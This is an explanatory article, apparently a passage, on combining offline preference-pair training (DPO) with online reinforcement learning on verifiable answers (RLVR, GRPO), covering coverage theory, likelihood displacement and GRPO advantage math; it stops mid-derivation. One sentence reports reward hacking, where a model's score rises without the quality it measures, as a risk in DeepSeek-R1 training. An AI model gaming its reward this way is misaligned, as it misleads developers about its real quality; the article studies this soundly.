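# Combining offline preference pairs with online reinforcement learning on questions with verifiable answers

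## Background: two ways to tell a model which answers are better

A language model first learns to continue text. Its developers then train it further to answer questions usefully and correctly. This later phase, called post-training, needs some signal of which answers are better than others. Developers can provide a fixed set of answer pairs with the better answer in each pair labeled. They can also have the model write answers during training and check each one against a known solution. Some training schemes use both methods at once.

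A developer can use a photograph of a grey cat asleep on a kitchen chair, and the question "Is there a cat on the chair?", to teach a model which answers are better in two ways. The first is to store the question with a chosen answer ("Yes, a grey cat is asleep on it") and a rejected answer ("No, the chair is empty"). The model later trains on this stored pair unchanged, however much the model itself has changed by then. The second is to store only the question and its key, "yes". During training, the model answers the question sixteen times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and a short program looks for "yes" or "no" in each answer. If eleven answers agree with the key, those eleven get 2 points each and the other five get none.

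Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining*, trained image-reading models on both kinds of data, using the same numbers as above (sixteen answers, each scored 2 or 0). Their models tended to neglect the image and answer from what is usual in text. So for the stored pairs, they altered the pixels of each image until the correct answer became unlikely, let the model answer from the altered image, and used that answer as the rejected one. They trained on about 10,000 of these pairs and on fresh answers to about 2,000 multiple-choice and yes/no questions.

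The preference pair can reflect a fine judgement about detail or tone as well as truth, but it covers only two answers, and the model may no longer be likely to give either. The sixteen fresh answers show what the model does now, but the check on them is crude because it gives full marks to "Yes, next to the dog" whether or not there is a dog.

### The policy and the probability of an answer

Given a prompt and the tokens (words or pieces of words) generated so far, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the answer ends. The model therefore assigns a probability to every complete answer. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, and write it as $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability of answer $y$ to prompt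 $x$ given the model's weights $\theta$. A *rollout* is a single answer drawn from the policy during training.

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and for long answers that product is absurdly small. Five hundred tokens at 0.9 each give about $10^{-23}$. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

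where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36 and log-probability −1.02. The five hundred tokens come to about −53. Long answers thus have low log-probabilities even when every step in them was likely, which is a nuisance for any method that compares answers of different lengths.

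Training on answers means moving these numbers. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook on post-training, writes the basic update as

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Moving the weights along the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ makes the answer more likely, and $\Psi$ measures how good the answer was. The update raises the answer's probability when $\Psi$ is positive and lowers it when $\Psi$ is negative.

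In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), $\Psi$ is always 1. Somebody writes a good answer, and training makes it more likely. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, began with SFT on answers that hired labelers wrote for about 13,000 prompts. But SFT never shows the model a bad answer marked as bad. Good demonstrations are also expensive. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one.

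### Reward, minus a penalty for drifting

Once every answer has a score, the *reward* $r(x,y)$, the obvious plan is to make the average score as high as possible. Left to itself the plan can ruin a model, because training reinforces whatever scores well, and that may be one stock reply. Developers therefore keep a *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the policy as it stood after SFT, and charge the policy for moving away from it:

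$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ r(x,y) \right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left( \pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \right).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over answers drawn from the policy. It is zero when the policy and the reference model assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy shifts towards answers that are improbable under the reference model. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

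Suppose the cat question has only two possible answers and the reference model gives "yes", the correct one, with probability 0.6. If training raises that probability to 0.9, the policy's divergence from the reference is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.4)$, or about 0.23. With 1 point for a correct answer and $\beta = 0.1$, the expected reward rises by 0.3 and the penalty is only 0.023, so the objective increases.

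How far should the policy go? The problem has an exact solution, on which Rafailov and colleagues build their method:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left( \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} \right),$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. In the cat case the odds of "yes" start at 1.5 and grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$ the best probability of "yes" is 0.80; at $\beta = 0.25$ it is 0.99. The reward only reweights what the reference model already offers, so an answer with probability zero there stays at zero however well it would have scored.

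Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty partly by the weakness of learned rewards, which are accurate only on text like the text they were trained on. This reason is weaker when a program checks the answers. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released models, kept the objective above but replaced the learned reward with a checking function that gave 10 points for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With a smaller penalty, the models still drifted further from the reference model, and their average score across all tests usually dropped. The choice of $\beta$ varies widely between papers. Liu and colleagues set it to 0.1, while *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used 0.001 with the same family of algorithm and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

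### What a program can check

A *closed-ended question* has either a fixed set of possible answers or one definite answer. A *verifier*, usually a program but sometimes another model, checks whether an answer is correct, and the score it gives is the *verified reward*.

For a multiple-choice question, the verifier compares the option letter in the answer with the letter in the key. For a yes/no question, it compares one word. Numbers are harder to check because the same value can be written in different ways. If the key is 0.5 and the model writes 2/4, comparing characters marks a right answer wrong. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, avoided this with Math-Verify, an open-source tool that treats the two as equal. Verifiers can also check some tasks that don't have short answers. DeepSeek-AI ran code against test cases,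 and *Tulu 3* included instructions with constraints that a program can test.

A question whose answer is easy to check may still be a poor one to train on. Lanchantin and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from their mathematics data, arguing that they encourage a model to pick an option without useful reasoning. Liu and colleagues, however, used only multiple-choice and yes/no questions for the part of their data with checkable answers. The concern is reasonable, because blind guessing on a balanced set of yes/no questions earns the reward half the time.

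An essay has no answer key. A program can count its words or confirm that it has a title, but it cannot settle whether the essay is good. Kyars, in *What is RLVR?*, the preface to an online book on verified rewards, calls writing "extremely unverifiable", and developers currently treat it that way. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a recent language model, describes training with verifiers in 13 domains but using preference-based rewards for the quality of documents. Preferences are a less definite standard than an answer key, and the labelers whom Ouyang and colleagues hired agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons.

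### Who judges, and when the answers were written

A developer has to decide who or what judges the answers and, separately, when the answers are generated. In practice, stored pairs usually go with preferences, and fresh answers with verifiers. In *offline* training, the answers exist before training starts, while in *online* training the current policy writes new ones for every update. Lanchantin and colleagues use the term *semi-online* for training between the two, where the copy of the model that writes the answers is synced with the policy only once every several updates.

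The judge can be a person who compares two answers, a *reward model*, or a verifier. A reward model is a network that learns from many such comparisons and can then score any answer by itself. A model can also make the comparisons. For one of its reward models, DeepSeek-AI assembled 66,000 pairs by having its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair four times, with the order of the answers randomised.

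Most of the work uses three algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a general reinforcement-learning method that trains on sampled answers and their rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) scores each answer against the others sampled for the same question. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, used a trained reward model to score 64 answers per question, although people tend to associate GRPO with verifiers. DPO can also use a verifier, which supplies the pair by identifying one correct answer and one incorrect answer.

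| Judge | Offline: answers exist before training | Online: the current policy writes the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference | DPO as Rafailov and colleagues proposed it | Rare |
| Reward model | DPO on the best- and worst-scoring answers, in Lanchantin and colleagues | PPO in Ouyang and colleagues; GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*; online DPO in Lanchantin and colleagues |
| Verifier | DPO on a correct and an incorrect answer, in Lanchantin and colleagues | PPO in *Tulu 3*; GRPO in *DeepSeek-R1* and for the closed-ended questions of Liu and colleagues; online DPO in Lanchantin and colleagues |

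The cell for online human judgement is nearly empty because people cannot compare thousands of answers between updates. Ouyang and colleagues gathered some comparisons of answers from policies already being trained with reinforcement learning, but most of their comparisons used answers from the earlier SFT models.

The stored pairs of Liu and colleagues don't fit any of the rows well. In each pair, the model wrote the rejected answer from a corrupted image, so that answer is presumably worse. This is a reasonable way to label the pairs, but it doesn't check the answers themselves, and a model can guess correctly from a corrupted image.

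### From human feedback to verified rewards

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI set the pattern for human-feedback training in 2022. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked answers, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings and ran PPO against it. Labelers preferred answers from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. This procedure required running several large networks and sampling constantly. DPO, introduced in 2023, removed both the separate reward model and the sampling. In *Tulu 3*, a DPO run took about 4 hours on one machine, while PPO took about 28 hours on two and scored slightly lower, though PPO had received little tuning. GRPO, introduced in 2024, kept the online sampling but removed PPO's value model, which predicts how much reward to expect and is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO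 instead uses the average score of a group of answers to the same question. In *DeepSeekMath*, it raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

*Tulu 3* (November 2024) gave training against verifiers its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It used RLVR as a finishing step after DPO, on about 30,000 prompts. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on grade-school mathematics from 84.3% to 87.6%, but its average across all tests only from 64.4 to 64.8. Two months later, *DeepSeek-R1* made the method central to training. DeepSeek-AI trained a first version, R1-Zero, without any SFT, using GRPO and rule-based rewards for correctness and format, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The full R1 model still learned from reward models on general questions, but only in the last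 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final stage, because longer exposure risked *reward hacking*, in which the score rises without the quality it is meant to measure. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, December 2026) lists SFT, preference training and RLVR as the three methods of post-training. Reinforcement learning took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pre-training for R1, and more than 1.7 times as many for Beam, a model from October 2026. Much of that time is spent on sampling, so reinforcement learning's share of the arithmetic is smaller. Developers now often train several specialists and then teach a single model from all of them. *Motif 3* has six specialists trained with GRPO, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve, which start from a model already trained with SFT and a general round of RLVR.

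## What a fixed set of preference pairs can and cannot teach

Developers who train on stored pairs mostly use DPO or one of its variants. DPO starts from the same penalized objective as reinforcement learning, and in theory both lead to the same optimal policy. But the DPO loss is computed only on the answers in the data set, which limits what a model can learn from them.

### From the penalized objective to a loss on pairs

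The best policy under the penalized objective is the reference model with every probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divided by $Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues took logarithms of that equation and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The *log-ratio* is the logarithm of the fraction. It is positive when the policy gives an answer a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative when the policy gives it a lower one.

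$Z(x)$ is hard to estimate because it is a sum over every answer the model could give. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculate in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that a usable estimate takes about $10^{40}$ samples if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and $\beta$ is 0.1.

Comparing two answers to the same prompt removes the term. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, assumes that a judge prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Since $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, it cancels in the subtraction. The trained policy $\pi_\theta$ now takes the place of $\pi^*$. If $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ are its log-ratios for the chosen and the rejected answer, the difference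 in rewards becomes the margin

$$m = \beta\,(\rho_w - \rho_l),$$

and the DPO loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$. Minimizing it makes the judge's actual choices as probable as possible under the model. Its gradient is

$$-\beta\, \sigma(-m) \left[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \right].$$

Each step therefore pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down, with the same weight $\sigma(-m)$ on both. Some values for $\beta = 0.1$:

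| Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.622 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| −5 | −10 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| +10 | −20 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

The policy starts out equal to the reference model, so every pair begins with a weight of 0.5. A pair's weight shrinks once the policy ranks it correctly, so pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly come to dominate the update. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

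With log-ratios of +2 and −3, the chosen answer is about 7 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the rejected answer is about 20 times less likely, as one would hope. With log-ratios of −5 and −10, the chosen answer is about 150 times less likely than it was under the reference model. The loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, which is 5.

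### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

This happens often in practice. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it *likelihood displacement* and show that it occurs even when training on one prompt at a time with one-token answers. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, averaged over ten prompts. This did little harm because the probability moved to lower-case "yes" and to the same word with a leading space. But when they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of the opposite answer, "Yes", rose sharply.

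This happens because a language model's last layer scores tokens using a vector for each one. One DPO step on a single-token pair changes each token's score roughly in proportion to the inner product of its vector with the chosen vector minus the rejected one. Suppose two numbers describe each word, one for agreement and one for emphasis: "Yes" is (1, 0), "No" is (−1, 0) and "Never" is (−1.5, 1). "No" minus "Never" is then (0.5, −1). The inner product with this difference is 0.5 for "Yes" and −0.5 for "No", so a step meant to favor "No" over "Never" also favors "Yes" over "No". The subtraction removes most of the disagreement that "No" and "Never" share, even though disagreement was the point of the answer.

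For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal vectors. It sums the vectors over each answer's tokens, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. They then trained models on groups of 512 pairs, with scores that differed between groups. The chosen answer's probability fell further in groups with more similar pairs, and did not fall in those with the least similar pairs. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict these falls.

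Razin and colleagues tried to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers labeled by a judge model. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Training on all the pairs cut the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected similarity scores raised it. Adding an SFT term, which directly rewards a high probability for the chosen answer, also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) likewise attributes the near absence of falling likelihoods in its own runs to an SFT term, but it includes no test without one.

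Later work shows that the effect persists. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen answers that became less likely in the first pass through the data kept becoming less likely in each of the next three. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same decline on test data. The size of the effect varies. *ACPO* (2026), which trained image-reading models, tracked $\beta$ times the log-ratio. For chosen answers, this value rose early and then fell to about +2, so they lost some of their gains but were still more likely than under the reference model. For rejected answers, it fell to about −25, which accounted for nearly all of the margin.

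A fall in the chosen answer's likelihood can even be desirable. Suppose three possible answers have true rewards 0, 1 and 2, the reference model gives each a probability of one third, and $\beta = 1$. The stored pairs compare only the two worse answers. If the policy correctly generalises the trend to the unseen best answer, the three probabilities become 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The chosen answer becomes less likely because the best answer becomes more likely. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect in a simulation with 100 answers described by 16 shared features, where the best answer was missing from the pairs. In a second simulation, the answers had no features in common, and DPO still raised the likelihood of the unseen answers on average, although the data contained no information about their quality.

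On mathematics there is less room for a lucky shift, because few answers are correct; *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several earlier papers in which DPO lowered mathematical performance. Correct and incorrect solutions also share many intermediate steps and symbols, so pushing down the incorrect one pushes down parts of the correct one. Oh, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, measured this conflict and found it much stronger on mathematics than on dialogue or film reviews. They also compared offline methods on seven mathematics benchmarks, after sampling eight solutions per training problem from the model itself. The average accuracies, in percent, were:

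| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8 | 43.6 | 29.6 |
| SFT | 40.8 | 45.7 | 29.0 |
| DPO | 47.9 | 45.6 | 29.7 |
| RPO (DPO with an SFT term) | 45.3 | 45.7 | 29.5 |
| DPOP (DPO with a penalty if the chosen answer becomes less likely) | 44.9 | 47.2 | 25.0 |

DPO helped one of the three models a great deal and another hardly at all, but it did not lower any model's average score. The two variants designed to keep the chosen answer's likelihood from falling did worse than plain DPO in four of six cases. Falling likelihood is therefore a warning sign, but on its own it does not reliably show that the model has become worse.

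### What different pairs contrast

How similar the two answers in a pair are depends largely on where they came from. In the original recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, the SFT model writes both answers and a person picks one, though a judge model can do the picking instead. Such a pair teaches whatever drove the choice, which may be accuracy, tone or length. The label records only which answer was preferred, not why or how good either one was. Matrenok and colleagues point out that both answers may be better than what the policy now produces, and DPO will still push down the probability of the rejected one.

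Many developers reuse public collections of preference pairs instead of gathering their own. Other models generated the answers in these pairs, and the reference model may assign all of them low probability. Rafailov and colleagues reduce this mismatch by fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen answers before training on the pairs.

When a verifier selects one correct and one incorrect sample for each pair, questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong yield no pairs. A pair teaches the model which of its own attempts succeed, but it doesn't show where the failed attempt went wrong, and DPO lowers the probability of the correct steps before the error as well as the error itself. One remedy is to pair individual steps. Oh and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-4B-Base with an existing set of about 10,000 step-level pairs, and DPO averaged 44.2%, compared with 47.9% when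 trained on pairs of whole solutions. They suspect the gap is partly due to the model not having written the step-level data itself, so the comparison doesn't settle whether step-level pairs are better.

The wrong answers are still useful. On LeetCode problems, Matrenok and colleagues found that SFT on correct programs alone lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's average pass rate from 20.9% to 18.8%, while DPO raised it to 30.2%. Their own method, which uses each program's score instead of converting scores into pairs, reached 32.7%. These results suggest that most of the gain came from contrasting better and worse programs, and that reducing two scores to a ranking lost some information.

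Verified pairs also fit the Bradley–Terry model badly. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an incorrect one earns 0, the model predicts that the correct answer wins 73% of comparisons, but under a verifier it wins all of them. Song and colleagues note that Bradley–Terry allows deterministic preferences only if rewards have no upper limit. DPO on these pairs therefore has no finite margin at which to stop. The weight it gives each pair shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, and in practice the learning rate and the number of steps determine how far the policy moves.

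A third source is deliberate construction, as in the stored pairs of Liu and colleagues, where the model answers from an altered image. The developer then knows what the pair contrasts, which in that case is whether the model uses the image. But the policy may rarely make the constructed mistake. DPO still gives the pair the full starting weight of 0.5, because the margin depends on how the answers' probabilities have changed relative to the reference model, not on how likely the answers are. The policy can then lower the loss by making an already improbable answer even less likely, which hardly changes what users see.

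### Why the pairs have to cover what the model may say

The general argument against relying on fixed pairs is that a low loss indicates good behavior only if the data contain, or sufficiently resemble, the answers the policy may generate. The loss contains only the probabilities of the stored answers. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) makes this precise: DPO has no preference signal for an answer that never appears in the data. Training still changes that answer's probability, because all answers depend on the same weights and their probabilities must add up to one. The trained policy may then give users answers quite unlike the stored ones.

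How much resemblance is enough? Song and colleagues gave an early formal answer in 2024, using *coverage*, a measure of how well the data represent the answers that a policy might give. Their strong condition, global coverage, requires a constant $C$ such that

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C \quad \text{for every policy } \pi, \text{ prompt } x \text{ and answer } y.$$

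If the reference model wrote the stored answers, global coverage means that this model gives every possible answer a probability of at least $1/C$. Under this condition, DPO falls short of the best policy by at most an amount proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is its average squared error in estimating rewards on the data.

Without global coverage, the guarantee disappears. Suppose there are three answers, the reference model gives the third probability zero, and the best policy gives the first two with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. DPO might learn 0.693 and 0.297, an error of 1% on each. The remaining 0.01 goes to the third answer, which makes the KL divergence and the penalty infinite, even though the policy fits the stored data almost perfectly.

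Reinforcement learning needs less coverage from the preference pairs than DPO does. It samples from the current policy and penalizes drift from the reference model, which keeps the policy within a limited KL divergence of that model. Song and colleagues prove that the pairs then only need to cover policies within that limit, provided that the learned reward is bounded. The theorem assumes a reward model fitted to the same stored pairs, so the advantage doesn't come from extra labels. Based on this result, they proposed a hybrid that keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabeled answers. On a summarization task, the hybrid raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% with DPO to 50.5%, which was still below published results for PPO.

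These conditions are much more demanding for long answers than for short ones. If a model can only say "yes" or "no" and gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, then $C$ is 2.5 and a single pair covers both answers. If it reasons for 500 tokens, each with probability 0.9, the whole answer has probability $10^{-23}$ and $C$ is at least $10^{23}$, so the guarantee is worthless. The constant in the narrower condition can also be enormous. A perfect verifier would remove the error in the reward, and the bound for reinforcement learning would then no longer depend on coverage. But the theorem assumes that training finds the best policy for the given reward, and training can't reinforce correct answers that the model never samples.

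Coverage does not fully explain the gap between offline and online training. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used an algorithm closely related to DPO and found that online training did better than offline training at the same KL divergence. They then saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs, and trained a new policy on them offline, so that both policies had the same data in a different order. If coverage were the only cause, the gap should have closed, but it remained on three of four tasks. The exception was a set of chatbot comparisons.

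High-quality answers did not close the gap between offline and online training either. Tang and colleagues generated pairs with the finished online policy, but a policy trained offline on them barely improved on the SFT model. Pairs worked better when the SFT model, from which training starts, had written at least one of the answers. The offline policies were better than the online ones at identifying the preferred answer in a stored pair, but worse at writing answers. The loss on stored pairs directly trains a policy to rank answers, which is a different skill from writing them.

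Most of the policies in this experiment had only 770 million parameters, and when Tang and colleagues used larger ones, the gap between online training and the shuffled data narrowed on two of three tasks. The gap vanished when they replaced the contrastive loss with plain SFT on the winning answer. So the order of the data seems to matter mainly for losses that lower the probability of some answers, perhaps because doing this to an answer the current policy would not give does little to improve the policy.

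More recent theory treats coverage as changing during training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that each sufficiently large batch of fresh pairs moves the policy closer to the target, which makes the next batch more informative. Online DPO needs a number of pairs proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, while any method restricted to pairs from the initial policy needs a number proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case. For an error of 0.01, those factors are 4.6 and 10,000. The proof assumes a simple class of policies, whose log-ratios are linear in fixed features, and a judge that follows Bradley–Terry exactly. It doesn't explain what Tang and colleagues found with shuffled data, which included the later, more informative pairs.

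### What stored pairs add to new ones

Stored pairs are still useful even though fresh comparisons are much better, because they need no new labels and can spare the model from exploring what is already known. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem about this saving in exploration. (The hybrid method of Song and colleagues has the same full name but uses no new labels.) In each round, the current policy and a second policy built from earlier versions answer the same prompt, and a judge picks the better answer. The algorithm adds this pair to the other new pairs, draws $\gamma$ stored pairs, and minimizes the DPO loss on both sets together. An extra term lowers the probability of answers that the second policy already gives, which encourages the current policy to try others.

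After $T$ rounds, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the best policy found falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times

$$(V_{\max} + R_{\max})\, e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{(1+\gamma/T) \cdot \mathrm{SEC} \cdot \log(|\Pi| T/\delta) \log T}{T}}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration, and $V_{\max}$ limits how far they can move from the reference model. The sequential exploration coefficient (SEC) measures how often the algorithm can still encounter answers on which its earlier data are uninformative. Stored pairs reduce the SEC but also increase the factor $1+\gamma/T$. That increase has only a mild effect, since setting $\gamma = T$ multiplies the bound by $\sqrt{2}$.

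When $d$ known features determine the reward, the bound depends on $\sqrt{d \cdot d_{\mathrm{hyb}}/T}$, where $d_{\mathrm{hyb}}$ counts the directions that the stored pairs leave poorly explored. If there are 100 features and 25 directions remain poorly explored, the algorithm needs about a quarter as many new labels as it would without useful stored pairs. The stored pairs need not contain any near-optimal answers, because bad answers also carry information about the features.

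Bose and colleagues prove that purely offline and purely online methods cannot do better than $\sqrt{d^2/T}$ in the worst case, with $T$ counting the stored pairs in the offline case, and conclude that the hybrid beats both. This holds for the dependence on $d$ and $T$, but only the hybrid's bound includes the factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$, which is 7.4 for a maximum reward of 1 and about 22,000 for a maximum of 5. Their experiment was a simulation with 500 possible answers and 500 stored pairs, and it used no language model. The hybrid came closer to the optimum than the online methods that used the same total number of pairs.

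The assumptions hold to very different degrees for language models. One is that the policies under consideration include the exact optimal policy. A large network may come close to meeting this assumption, but nobody can check. Another is that $\beta$ times the log-ratio never exceeds $V_{\max}$ in absolute value; the value of −25 in *ACPO* would require a $V_{\max}$ of at least 25. A third is that the algorithm finds the exact minimum of its loss in every round, whereas real training takes a few gradient steps.

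The theorem assumes that the judge's preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model with bounded rewards. This assumption matters most for closed-ended questions, because a verifier that always picks the correct answer implies unbounded rewards. $R_{\max}$ is then infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The theorem also assumes that new feedback compares two answers, whereas GRPO uses the verifier's score for every answer in a group. The result makes it plausible that old pairs can reduce the new feedback a model needs, but it gives no guarantee for DPO combined with GRPO.

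## How GRPO learns from checked answers

GRPO compares each answer's score with the average for its group. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, the update has a short formula, which shows which questions a model can learn from and how similar GRPO is to DPO.

### One step with eight answers

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question eight times and picks the right letter twice. The verifier gives the two correct answers a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around the mean, is 0.433. GRPO gives answer $i$ the *advantage*

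$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where $G$ is the number of answers in the group. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or −0.58. The advantages add up to zero, so two strong pushes upward balance six weak pushes downward.

Multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant leaves the advantages unchanged. If a correct answer earns 2 points instead of 1, the mean becomes 0.5, the standard deviation becomes 0.866, and the advantage is still (2 − 0.5)/0.866 = 1.73. (Most code adds a tiny constant to the denominator, so the match isn't quite exact.) In the penalized objective, by contrast, doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving $\beta$. A developer who wants GRPO to penalize drift less therefore has to lower $\beta$ itself.

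Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences in reward. Suppose all eight answers are wrong, but four of them earn 0.1 points for correct formatting. Those four get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, the same as if half the group had answered correctly.

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. It doesn't locate the mistake in a wrong answer, and the tokens of a harmless mistake in a correct answer get +1.73 like the rest.

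Sampling is slow, so developers often make several updates with one batch of answers. After the first update, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote them. GRPO corrects for this with a probability ratio for each token,

$$u_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the answers. GRPO also limits, or *clips*, this ratio. The clipped ratio $\tilde u_{i,t}$ equals $u_{i,t}$ inside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$, and the nearest end of that range otherwise. Each token then has the term

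$$\min\left( u_{i,t} A_i,\; \tilde u_{i,t} A_i \right) - \beta D_{i,t}.$$

To get the objective for one question, GRPO adds up the terms within each answer, divides each sum by the answer's length in tokens, and averages the results over the group.

Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token in a correct answer with advantage 1.73 had probability 0.50 when the model wrote it. If an update raises this to 0.55, the ratio is 1.1 and the token contributes 1.1 × 1.73, or 1.90, to the objective. Once the probability passes 0.60, the ratio exceeds 1.2 and the token's gradient is zero. For a token in a wrong answer, the gradient becomes zero when the ratio falls below 0.8. The limit is one-sided because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms. If a token in a correct answer has become less likely, it still has a gradient that can raise its probability.

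The last term is the KL penalty, which GRPO estimates separately for each token:

$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1.$$

A token with probability 0.5 under the policy and 0.4 under the reference model costs 0.023, times $\beta$.

Many developers now leave out the KL penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a rule-based verifier, unlike a learned reward model, stays accurate however far the policy drifts from the reference model. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs. But in *Tulu 3*, average scores were lower with smaller penalties, which suggests that the penalty also protects abilities the verifier doesn't check.

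### The size of an update

At the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect. Without the KL term and the division by length, the update for one question is the average of $A_i g_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$.

If $k$ of the $G$ answers are correct, the mean reward is $k/G$ and the standard deviation is

$$s = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

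Each correct answer has the advantage $(G-k)/(Gs)$ and each wrong one $-k/(Gs)$. Let $\bar g_+$ be the average gradient of the correct answers and $\bar g_-$ that of the wrong ones. Then

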